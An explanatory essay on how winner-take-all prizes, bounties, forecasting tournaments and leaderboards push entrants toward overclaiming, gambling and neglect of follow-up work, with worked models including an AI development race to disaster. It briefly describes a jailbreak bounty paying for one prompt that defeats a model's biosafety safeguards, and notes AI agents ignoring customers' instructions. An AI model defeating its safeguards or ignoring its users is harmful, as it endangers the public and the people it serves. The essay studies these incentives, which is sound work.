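# Winner-take-all prizes and how they distort risk reports and safety effort

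## What is a winner-take-all prize, and why do sponsors use it?

A winner-take-all prize goes entirely to the best entrant in a contest, or to the first one who meets its terms, and the others are not paid for their work. Governments and private donors have offered such prizes for centuries. Napoleon's government promised 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies, and in 1809 it awarded the money to Nicolas François Appert, whose method of heating food in sealed jars became the basis of canning. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes both prizes and a recent revival, with federal agencies offering $247,000 under the main US prize law in fiscal year 2011 and more than $37 million in 2018.

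Organisations that build or study AI now also use contests to find out how dangerous AI systems are. They run forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events. They offer bounties, which are payments for verified flaws, usually only to the first person who reports each one. They hold red-teaming competitions, in which participants have permission to attack a system and look for its weaknesses, and they publish leaderboards that rank models by their test scores. All these contests produce risk reports, which are statements by participants about how likely or serious a danger is, such as a probability, a description of a security hole, an attack success rate or a safety score.

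A participant overclaims by reporting more certainty, severity or performance than the evidence supports. Orteig had little reason to worry about this, because it was easy to verify whether Lindbergh had landed in Paris. The buyer of a risk report often has more reason to worry, because they may find out late, or never, whether the report was accurate.

### The forms of the prize

In its purest form, a winner-take-all prize is a single sum for the best entry. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of Netflix, which offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm could best predict how its users would rate films. Netflix wanted a better algorithm, but it paid for first place, whatever the margin. In the standard design for forecasting and machine learning contests, according to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin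 and colleagues, 2025), the organiser scores every entry against known outcomes, adds up the scores and picks the entrant with the best total.

A looser version of the winner-take-all prize pays the top few entrants. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year on the results of the main US college basketball tournament, and in 2017 it gave prizes to the top five. The organiser of such a contest hopes for good statistical models, but entrants are paid only for their rank, and sixth place earns no more than last.

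Sometimes the prize is a status given to everyone who ranks above a cut-off. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of geopolitical outcomes, including the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The most accurate group won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, helped write. The volunteers who supplied that project's forecasts also competed with each other, and the top 2% became "superforecasters", a title that brought bragging rights and a paid trip to a conference. The sponsor wanted to learn how likely the events were and who was good at judging them, while the volunteers earned the title by rank alone. The title now has a market value, since the company Good Judgment sells the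 forecasts of nearly 200 professional superforecasters. Top performers among the more than 100,000 users of its open site have a chance to join them, according to its page *Who are the Superforecasters?*

Bug bounties reward the first entrant rather than the best. Google has paid outsiders for flaws in its web services since 2010, and only the first person to report a previously unknown flaw qualifies, a rule it states as "First in, best dressed." The standard reward for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's most sensitive servers is $101,010, and an exceptionally good report raises it by half. Many people can win in the same year, so the contest is winner-take-all for each flaw rather than for the whole programme. Someone who independently finds the same flaw a day later gets nothing, even though Google could learn from the second discovery that attackers could probably find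 it too.

AI companies have adopted bounties to find dangers in their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. One prompt had to get answers to all five of the programme's questions on biological safety from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. A company that posts such a bounty wants to know whether there is a hole in its safeguards and what it looks like, so it pays for a working demonstration.

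The last form of prize is a high public rank, which carries no cash but can bring jobs or customers. Witkowski and colleagues note that recruiters use Kaggle's rankings to hire the developers of the best algorithms. The best-known ranking of AI models is Arena, which orders models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The developer of the top model gets attention that it would otherwise have to buy. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers for whom Arena, then called LMArena, evaluated models. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. That money goes to Arena and not to the lab in first place, but it gives some idea of how much developers care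 about their rank.

### Scoring a probability

Most risk reports are hard to mark right or wrong. A forecast that gave an accident a 20% chance may have been good even if the accident happened. Meteorologists addressed this problem in the 1950s with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

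The usual example is the quadratic rule, a version of the Brier score that decided the IARPA tournaments:

R = 1 − (y − x)²

Here y is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a perfectly wrong one scores 0.

To see why the rule favours honesty, take a forecaster who believes that the event has probability p but reports y. With probability p the score will be 1 − (1 − y)², and with probability 1 − p it will be 1 − y². The expected score is therefore

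p[1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − p)[1 − y²] = 1 − p + 2py − y² = [1 − p(1 − p)] − (y − p)²

The bracket on the right depends only on p, so the forecaster's report affects only the last term. Reporting y while believing p worsens the expected score by exactly (y − p)², which is zero only when y equals p.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will break a new model's safeguards within a month of its release. The table gives the consequences of five possible reports.

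| Report (y) | Score if the safeguards break | Score if they hold | Expected score | Cost of misreporting | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

An honest report earns the highest expected score, but a report close to the forecaster's true belief scores almost as well. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 10% gives up one hundredth of a point, so another small reward that depends on the report can outweigh the loss.

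The last column shows variance, which measures how widely a score scatters around its average. A report of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens. A report of 0 earns a perfect score four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, so its average is slightly lower than the honest report's and its spread is much wider. The extra spread gains nothing on average for forecasters paid in proportion to their scores, but forecasters paid only for finishing first may well want it.

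So the guarantee of honesty depends on both the score and the payment. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a weather forecaster's bonus, which has to rise in proportion to the score because a bonus that starts at some threshold undoes the good properties of the rule. Witkowski and colleagues point out that payment in proportion to a proper score is rare outside experimental laboratories. Most organisers use the score to rank people and then pay them according to rank.

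### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Measuring it takes many forecasts. The usual method is to collect, for example, all the events that the forecaster gave about a 30% chance and count how many occurred. If the share is close to 30%, and the shares for other probabilities match as well, the forecaster is well calibrated.

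A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose outsiders test 100 AI models and break 20 of them. A forecaster who gives every model a 20% chance of breaking is perfectly calibrated and gets an average score of 0.84 under the quadratic rule, but hasn't identified which models are more likely to break. A better-informed forecaster gives 30% to the weaker half and 10% to the stronger half. Fifteen models break in the first group and five in the second, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the average score rises to 0.85. MacKay shows how to split a score into one part for calibration (he uses the older term "reliability") and another for the ability to tell cases apart, which statisticians call resolution.

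If the informed forecaster overclaims by reporting 50% for the weaker half of the models and 0 for the stronger half, the sorting is as good as before. But the average score falls to 0.825, below that of the lazy forecaster who knew nothing about any particular model. A sponsor who took the numbers at face value would also believe that half of the models were unbreakable, when a tenth of that half could be broken.

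People can learn to avoid this. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback, seem to be particularly well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes the Good Judgment Project's members as exceptionally well calibrated. The project's researchers credit this partly to training and teamwork, and partly to incentives designed for accuracy. The project also gave members status by rank, so a reward for the top few does not always ruin calibration.

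### The sponsors' reasons

Even if paying by rank weakens the case for honesty, sponsors have good reasons to do it, the most obvious of which is publicity. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix contest would have created the same stir without the prospect of winning a million dollars. The same sum split into small payments to thousands of entrants would have been less newsworthy. A large prize also attracts people the sponsor would never have thought to hire. And a contest can stimulate private investment worth many times the prize, according to *Guidance on the Use of Challenges and Prizes to Promote Open Government* (Zients, 2010), the memorandum in which the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies to use prizes.

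A single winner is also simpler to administer, because the sponsor makes one payment, runs one set of tax and identity checks, and sometimes faces fewer legal difficulties. Under the US statute of 2010, participants in federal contests must also assume the risks and waive claims against the government. Google goes further, stating in its rules that its bounty is "not a competition" but a discretionary programme that it can cancel at any time.

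A prize also spares the sponsor from having to judge effort. With a grant or contract, an agency picks one organisation in advance and pays it as the work proceeds, so somebody has to decide who is likely to succeed and later whether they are trying. In a prize contest, as the US General Services Administration explains in *Prize competitions*, the agency rewards completed work and pays only the winners. The sponsor therefore only has to inspect the result. It may also pay out nothing if nobody wins, as happened in 2005 when NASA sponsored a contest for technologies that might help to build a space elevator.

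Prizes are popular, but the Congressional Research Service found limited information on whether federal prizes spur innovation. It also reports that experts see prizes as a complement to grants and contracts, not a replacement for them.

### The best entry and the true picture

These reasons are strongest when the sponsor needs one excellent solution. Orteig needed one aeroplane to reach Paris. He paid nothing for failed attempts, and if the prize led some entrants to try long shots, that was arguably good, because only the best attempt counted. The six kinds of prize in the Zients memorandum mostly fit this pattern or aim at publicity, skills and new markets. None is intended for measurement. Contests to collect information appear only in the memorandum's legal section, as something government auditors have allowed where an agency already has a duty to gather the information.

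A sponsor who needs an accurate picture of a risk, by contrast, relies on the losing reports as well as the winning one. A company might ask fifty forecasters how likely outsiders are to break its new model, and have to decide on Friday whether to release it. Nothing will have happened by then to score the forecasts against, so the company must act on all fifty reports, including the forty-nine that will eventually lose, and a distortion in any of them can affect the decision. Witkowski and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between innovation contests, in which entrants choose how hard to work and the designer wants the best possible product, and forecasting contests, in which entrants choose what to say given what they know and the designer wants that knowledge passed on accurately.

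Many sponsors want a contest to serve two purposes. A forecasting tournament can both find talented people and estimate probabilities, and a ranking is a natural way to find talent if the results don't depend mostly on luck. A jailbreak bounty can also have two purposes. OpenAI needs only one good report to fix a particular hole, so a $50,000 prize for the first one is sensible. To judge how hard its model is to break, OpenAI would also need to know how many people tried, how long they spent and what failed, but the prize doesn't pay for that information.

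## Why does paying only the winner reward taking risks?

In a winner-take-all contest, second place pays the same as last, so only outstanding results matter, and a risky approach can produce more of those than a steady one. Suppose a security researcher has a week for a jailbreak contest. They could work through the known kinds of attack and expect a few modest findings, or spend the whole week on one unusual idea that will probably fail. Working through the known attacks may well teach the sponsor more on average, but if the sponsor pays only for the best entry, the unusual idea may give the researcher a better chance of winning.

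### A worked example

Suppose each entrant's result is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One entrant can switch to a riskier method whose results are worse on average (a mean of −0.5) but twice as spread out (a standard deviation of 2).

Against a single rival the switch is a mistake. The gap between the two results is normal, with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 2² + 1² = 5, so the entrant wins with probability

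Φ(−0.5/√5) ≈ 0.41

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The careful method would have won half the time.

With more rivals, the entrant has to beat the best of them. A result of x beats one rival with probability Φ(x), and k independent rivals with probability Φ(x)ᵏ. Averaging over all the results the entrant might get, with f(x) as their density, gives

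P(win) = ∫ Φ(x)ᵏ f(x) dx

Numerical integration produces these chances of winning:

| Rivals | Careful method | Riskier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 99 | 1% | 7% |

Switching from the careful method to the riskier one improves an entrant's chance of winning when there are three or more careful rivals, and against 99 it multiplies that chance by seven. With nine rivals, the best of their results averages about 1.5. A careful entrant gets above 1.5 about 7% of the time and a gambler about 16%. The gambler also gets many more terrible results, but an ordinary result would have lost too. Against nine rivals, the riskier method would give the better chance of winning until its mean fell to about −1.2.

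The other nine entrants can reason the same way. If all ten switch to the risky method, each again has a 10% chance of winning, but none would gain by returning to the careful method, because a lone careful entrant would win only about 5% of the time. The average result falls from 0 to −0.5, while the best of the ten rises from about 1.5 to about 2.6. The switch therefore helps a sponsor who needs one excellent entry but hurts a sponsor who relies on all ten.

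Contestants can gamble in different ways, depending on the contest. A forecaster can report a more extreme probability than they believe, and a developer can test many versions of a model and submit the one with the luckiest score.

### Leaders and laggards

An entrant's position also affects whether a gamble is worthwhile. Suppose two entrants start the final round with one 2 points ahead, and each can choose a careful method or a riskier one. If both choose the careful method, the trailing entrant wins about 8% of the time. Switching to the riskier method raises that to 13%, because only a large swing can help and the riskier method produces more of them. The leader would cut their chance of winning from 92% to 75% by choosing the riskier method while the trailing entrant stayed with the careful one.

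*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest that runs over time, in which two agents pay a running cost to stay in. Each can advance at a steady pace or make a risky move that speeds up or sets back their progress at random. The agent in front may win at any moment, and either can quit. In Liu's equilibrium (a set of plans that no agent can improve on alone), the follower gambles for as long as they stay in, however poor the odds. A follower who played safe would stay behind a leader who did the same, and so would keep paying the running cost only to lose.

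If the risky move is no better on average than the safe one, the leader plays safe. If it is somewhat better, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to make them quit. If it is much better, both agents use it all the time.

Laboratory experiments generally support the claim that laggards take more risk. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that trailing participants took significantly more risk than front runners, and took more the further behind they were. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) reports that Nieken and Sliwka (2010) gave one of two players a head start and found that the other tended to take more risk. However, *Skewing the odds*, a theoretical analysis of contests in which entrants don't know how strong their rivals are, concludes that weak entrants do not always choose high-risk strategies.

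### Contests between equals

Gambling can benefit entrants even when nobody is behind. The early economic theory of tournaments, beginning with Lazear and Rosen in 1981, examined how hard entrants would work when luck was outside their control. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide 2000, final version published 2002) let entrants choose the spread of their results as well as the average. Raising the average took effort, but widening the spread did not. Entrants then behaved in a way Hvide called "risky and lazy". The two go together because the more luck decides a contest, the less an extra hour of work improves anyone's chance of winning.

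In the extreme case, entrants choose no effort and unlimited variance. This result assumes that taking risk carries no penalty and that entrants judge themselves correctly. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players*, a 2025 paper that extends the model, finds that entrants who overrate their ability can take less risk than realistic ones. Hvide suggested ranking people by how close they came to an intermediate benchmark, so that an extremely high result would no longer win.

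Seel and Strack's model in *Gambling in Contests* (2012) leaves out effort. It resembles a casino tournament in which everyone starts with the same number of chips, gambles out of sight of the others, and stops when they choose or when they go broke. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins the prize.

Stopping at once cannot be an equilibrium. If everyone else keeps their 100 chips, a player can gamble until they reach 101 or go broke. With fair bets they reach 101 about 99% of the time and beat everybody. Since the others can do the same, play escalates until no player can gain by stopping earlier or later. For fair bets and n players who each start with x₀ chips, the share of players who finish with x or fewer is

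F(x) = (x / (n·x₀))^(1/(n−1))

for x up to n·x₀. With two players, final holdings spread evenly between 0 and 200 chips. With ten the top of the range is 1,000, yet the formula implies that half the players finish with fewer than 2 chips and about 77% finish below the 100 they started with. The average is still 100, because the bets are fair.

Players gamble even when the bets lose money on average. Seel and Strack found that the total loss is greatest when the bets are only slightly unfavourable, because players then carry on for much longer than they do under very bad odds. A method that is only a little worse than the careful one can therefore harm a sponsor more than an obviously bad method.

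*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses the most general model, in which entrants can choose any distribution of results with a given average and no results below zero. With the number of entrants held constant, a winner-take-all prize produces the widest spread of results and the strongest skew, with many poor results and a few very high ones. Paying everyone equally except the person in last place produces the narrowest spread. Adding entrants without adding prizes always widens the spread.

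They tested this on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% probability, on a scale from 0 to 50. The markers' average position could be at most 9. The computer then drew a result from each student's distribution and ranked the group. In the groups of four, the total prize money stayed the same and only its division changed.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
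|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The students gambled a little less than the theory predicts when the top prize was very large, but the results followed the predicted order. In separate two-player contests with the same winning and losing prizes as the first row, the observed standard deviation was 6.2, so adding two rivals raised it by almost half.

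Fang and Noe (2018) argue in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that tougher contests lead to more risk taking, which makes being selected a less reliable sign of ability. They conclude that a sponsor can sometimes pick better people by lowering the standard or limiting the number of contestants. The same may hold for a forecasting tournament used to find talent.

### Dividing the prize money

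Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, used Seel and Strack's model to work out how to divide a fixed sum among the ranks. For a sponsor who cares only about the best result, winner-take-all is always the best division, even when the gambles lose money on average. Paying only the winner spreads the results more widely, which raises the top result by more than the losses lower it.

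For a sponsor who cares about the average result, winner-take-all is the worst way to divide the prize money if the gambles lose money on average, and paying everyone but the last equally is the best. If the gambles make money on average, the order is reversed. If they are fair, the division changes the spread of results but not the average. Nutz and Zhang also considered a sponsor who wants to raise the fifth-best of ten results. With fair gambles, the best plan for that sponsor is to pay the top seven equally.

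In these models, a high result is a good one, whereas a risk report is good if it is accurate. The models are most comparable to risk reporting when the contest scores accuracy, as a forecasting tournament does. In such contests, the sponsor usually cares more about the average result than the best one.

Liu reached a different conclusion about the single prize, because the sponsor of the "Hail Mary" contest wants success as early as possible and therefore needs both agents to keep working. Liu extended the model so that the follower can also succeed, though at a lower rate than the leader. Suppose the leader has roughly a 30% chance of succeeding each month, the follower has a 10% chance, and staying in costs each of them $1,000 a month. With a total budget of $4,000, no split can keep both agents in for good, and the best plan is to give everything to the winner. With $6,000, the sponsor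 can offer slightly more than $3,000 to the winner and slightly less to the loser. Each agent then expects about $1,200 a month, which is more than the $1,000 cost, so neither quits. If the winner took the whole $6,000, an agent stuck in second place would expect only about $600 a month and would drop out after falling far enough behind.

In this example, winner-take-all is optimal only below $5,000. The result depends on there being two agents and on success ending the contest, so it doesn't directly apply to splitting the prize money in a large tournament. But it shows that a single prize can be the wrong choice even for a sponsor who wants just one success.

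### Evidence from the laboratory and from mutual funds

Experiments are the clearest way to test whether the prize causes the gambling. Embrey and colleagues tested Seel and Strack's model on 240 students at Maastricht University. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a 47% chance of going up in the main version. Students could stop their number at any time, and in the contest the student with the higher number won. In the last five rounds, students let the number run 82% of the time and finished with 12.9 on average, below the predicted 13.7. The average was about 14.7 both when the odds were almost even and when they were very bad, so the losses were largest in between, as the theory predicts.

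But the same students also played without a rival, with a chance of winning the prize proportional to their final number, so the best plan was to stop at once. They still let the number run 79% of the time and finished with 12.7. Much of the gambling in this experiment evidently came from something other than the contest, perhaps enjoyment of the game. When the odds were very bad, the students gambled slightly less against a rival than alone.

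Other experiments suggest that the setting matters too. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, found that the effect of relative pay on risk taking depended critically on whether people knew their peers' strategies and results. Kirchler and colleagues (2018) found that students took more risk only when a tournament paid for rank, while finance professionals also did so when they gained nothing but the rank itself. Public leaderboards may therefore lead professionals to take more risk even without prize money.

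Mutual funds offer a test outside the laboratory. Investors move money into the funds with the best recent returns, and the inflow rises steeply near the top of the rankings. Since fund companies earn fees on the money they manage, they face something like a yearly contest with a large first prize. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) compared the volatility of funds' returns before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at that point tended to increase their volatility more than those that were ahead, as one would expect if they were trying to catch up.

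Later work has made that finding less certain. Busse (2001) repeated the comparison with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. Kempf and colleagues (2009) found that the fear of losing their jobs restrains managers from taking risks. Young managers are more likely to be fired for very poor results than rewarded for very good ones, so they mainly try to avoid finishing last. However, Kim (2019) found that between 2000 and 2008 the rewards for a top rank became less steep and funds took less risk, which Fang and colleagues regard as consistent with their theory. The fund studies cannot hold everything else constant as an experiment can. They support the idea that steep rewards for rank encourage risk, but are weaker evidence that a typical fund that is behind takes more risk in the second half of the year.

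### When gambling does not pay

In the worked example, the riskier method does worse against only one or two rivals. The share of entrants who win also matters. Gaba and colleagues (2004) studied contests with several equal prizes in which entrants could choose only gambles that spread their results equally upwards and downwards. Entrants took as much risk as they could if fewer than half of them would win, and none if more than half would. Fang and colleagues found a less abrupt change when entrants could also choose lopsided gambles. When more than half would win, entrants still took some risk, but they chose gambles that usually turned out slightly well and occasionally very badly.

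Gambling also requires some control over risk. In Seel and Strack's two-player model, players gain from bets that lose on average because they can react to the results, stopping soon after a small win and carrying on after a loss. If they had to fix their stopping time in advance, they would stop at once. By the same logic, a tester who has to run prescribed checks in a fixed order has less room to gamble than one who can decide what to try next as results come in.

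Finally, a sponsor can discourage gambling by fining entrants for bad results. Suppose the sponsor in the worked example fines anyone whose result is below −2. A careful entrant's result is that low about 2% of the time, and a gambler's about 23%. Against nine rivals, gambling raises the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and the chance of a fine by about 20, so a fine of a little over a third of the prize removes the advantage.

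Penalties based on rank are harder to design well. Fang and colleagues show that lowering the payment for last place reduces risk taking, provided that the ranks above it don't all pay the same. Extending the penalty to the second-lowest rank, and then to the third, increases risk taking again, because entrants near the bottom no longer gain anything by moving up one place. A consolation prize can also increase risk taking. If four ranks pay 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from first place to last makes the payments more equal, but entrants take more risk because they lose less by finishing last.

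## Does a single prize increase effort, and does safety work get its share?

A sponsor may accept some gambling if a large prize also makes people work harder. Economists have studied how prizes affect effort since the early 1980s, and their answer depends on how much entrants differ in ability and how quickly extra work becomes burdensome.

### The case for a single prize

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared paying workers for their output with paying them for their rank. In the simplest version, two equally able workers each choose how hard to work, and luck then raises or lowers their output. The one who produces more earns a winner's wage W₁, and the other earns a loser's wage W₂. One more unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning by g, which is larger when luck matters less. Each worker therefore carries on until the cost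 of producing one more unit equals

(W₁ − W₂) × g

An employer who gains V from each unit wants workers to continue until the cost of one more unit equals V, so it should set the gap between the wages at V/g. Workers who care only about their average pay then work as hard as they would if they earned V per unit. If a unit is worth $100 and each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, the gap has to be about $3,500. Doubling that standard deviation would double the required gap.

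This is a good argument for paying by rank, since an employer can often see who did better without being able to measure by how much. But it doesn't require the loser to get nothing, because only the gap between the wages affects effort. The loser's wage also has to be high enough to make the job worth taking. The argument assumes that workers cannot choose how much luck affects their results, an assumption Hvide later dropped.

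Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked how to divide a fixed sum of prize money by rank when entrants differ in ability and each knows only their own. In their model, the entrant who makes the most effort always wins first prize. If each added unit of effort is no harder than the last, the sponsor gets the most total effort by putting all the money into first prize.

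Suppose three entrants compete for $12,000. Their abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the same effort costs an entrant of ability 0.5 twice as much as it costs an entrant of ability 1. An entrant of ability a beats both rivals with probability a². In equilibrium, that entrant's effort is (2/3)a³ times the prize money if first place takes everything, and (a²/2 − a³/3) times the prize money if the top two share it equally. The table lists effort as its cost to an entrant of ability 1.

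| Ability | Effort with one prize of $12,000 | Effort with two prizes of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $125 | $313 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.75 | $3,375 | $1,688 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Average over all abilities | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The second prize encourages the weaker entrants, who had little hope of coming first. But the stronger entrants cut their effort by much more, because second place now earns the same prize as first, and total effort halves.

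The result can change if costs are convex, meaning each extra hour of work costs more than the last. The strongest entrants are then already working so hard that more effort would be very costly to them, so the same prize money can draw more extra effort from the others. Moldovanu and Sela found that several prizes may be best in that case, but convex costs don't guarantee it. In the example above, a second prize increases total effort only if the cost rises faster than the cube of effort, so that doubling effort multiplies its cost by more than eight.

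### Evidence from software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined how many competitors a sponsor should admit, using data from 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve algorithm problems. Adding rivals made the typical entrant try less hard, presumably because each had a smaller chance of winning, but it raised the chance that at least one entrant would find an exceptional solution.

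The loss of effort was the stronger effect when the problem was fairly predictable. But when it was uncertain which approach would work, as with problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, the best result improved as more people entered.

Entrants also differ in how they respond to competition, which the average doesn't show. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied TopCoder contests that assigned programmers to groups at random, and found that most did worse when they faced more competitors but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects an earlier theoretical paper, offers an explanation. A strong entrant can win a small contest without trying very hard, but must try harder in a large one because somebody else will probably do well too.

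An open contest is therefore better suited to searching for an unknown hole in a new safeguard than to routine checks. The sponsor may also learn less from failed attempts than it hopes, because many of the people who failed may not have tried very hard.

### Work that the prize does not measure

The discussion so far has treated effort as a single task, but a safety tester has several, and a prize usually rewards only one. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how to pay someone who divides their attention between tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. A bonus for a measured task encourages the worker to spend more time on it and less on the others.

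Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor. The customer can easily see whether the work is finished on time, but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail. Suppose fast work is worthless without some care, and the contractor would take reasonable care for a flat fee. Within the simple contracts they consider, the customer should then pay the flat fee with no bonus for speed, however accurately the customer can measure it.

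The same problem can arise in safety testing. Suppose ten testers each have 40 hours to examine a new AI model. Finding a flaw takes five hours, and checking it, documenting it and helping the developers fix it takes another five. On a salary, each tester finds four flaws and finishes the work on all four. The company then announces a prize for the most alarming flaw and says it will judge each entry from a rough demonstration.

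If every flaw is equally likely to be the most alarming, a tester's chance of winning is their share of all the flaws found. When ten testers find four flaws each, everyone has a 10% chance. A tester who skips the follow-up work can find eight, which raises their chance to 8/44, or 18%, but leaves the company with eight unchecked reports.

Most testers probably care about more than the money, so suppose each would give up $300 to see one more flaw fixed. With a prize of $10,000, finding a fifth flaw would increase a tester's expected winnings by only about $220, so they all follow up on every flaw they find. With a prize of $20,000, the increase is about $440, and they start to neglect the follow-up. The gain shrinks as others do the same, and the testers settle at six flaws found and two finished each. Doubling the prize raises the total number of flaws found from 40 to 60 but cuts the number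 finished from 40 to 20.

The company could also pay for the follow-up work, if it can find a way to judge the quality of that work. Otherwise, a smaller prize would be better for the company than a larger one.

### Racing to the precipice

The first company to build a very powerful AI system might gain enormous profits and influence, a much larger prize than a bounty. Customers cannot easily see how carefully the company worked, so developers may neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models the race between AI developers.

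In this model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the safety level of the winning team only.

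A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity has the same role as the gap between the winner's and loser's wages in Lazear and Rosen's tournament.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the improvement is worth se for each extra win. Against this, the team runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

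se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', more capable teams can take more care. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

In the last case, every team knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking it. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up could still get ahead by taking fewer precautions, but the extra danger would cancel out what it gained by winning.

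The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as giving up every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the danger in every column. With more rivals, a careful team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The leader also tends to have a closer runner-up. An exception occurs when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

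Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If teams do know their own capabilities, revealing them can be safer than keeping them private when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

### Objections to the model

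The percentages are illustrations, since μ and e would be hard to measure for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge several simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity towards every other and leaving out how teams gradually react to each other.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes a race that has a single winner and then ends. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still have many customers. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, enmity is low and the model implies much less danger. The assumption fits better if an early lead would let one company dominate permanently.

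The model also assumes that every precaution is a handicap. Some safety work improves the product, such as making an AI agent less likely to ignore customers' instructions. Competition encourages that work, but it does less to encourage precautions against harm that would fall mainly on outsiders.

The model may also be too optimistic because it assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real teams can only estimate it, and a team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions and so is more likely to win. The winner may therefore be taking more risk than it realises, even if the teams' estimates are right on average.

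### How OpenAI has acted under competition

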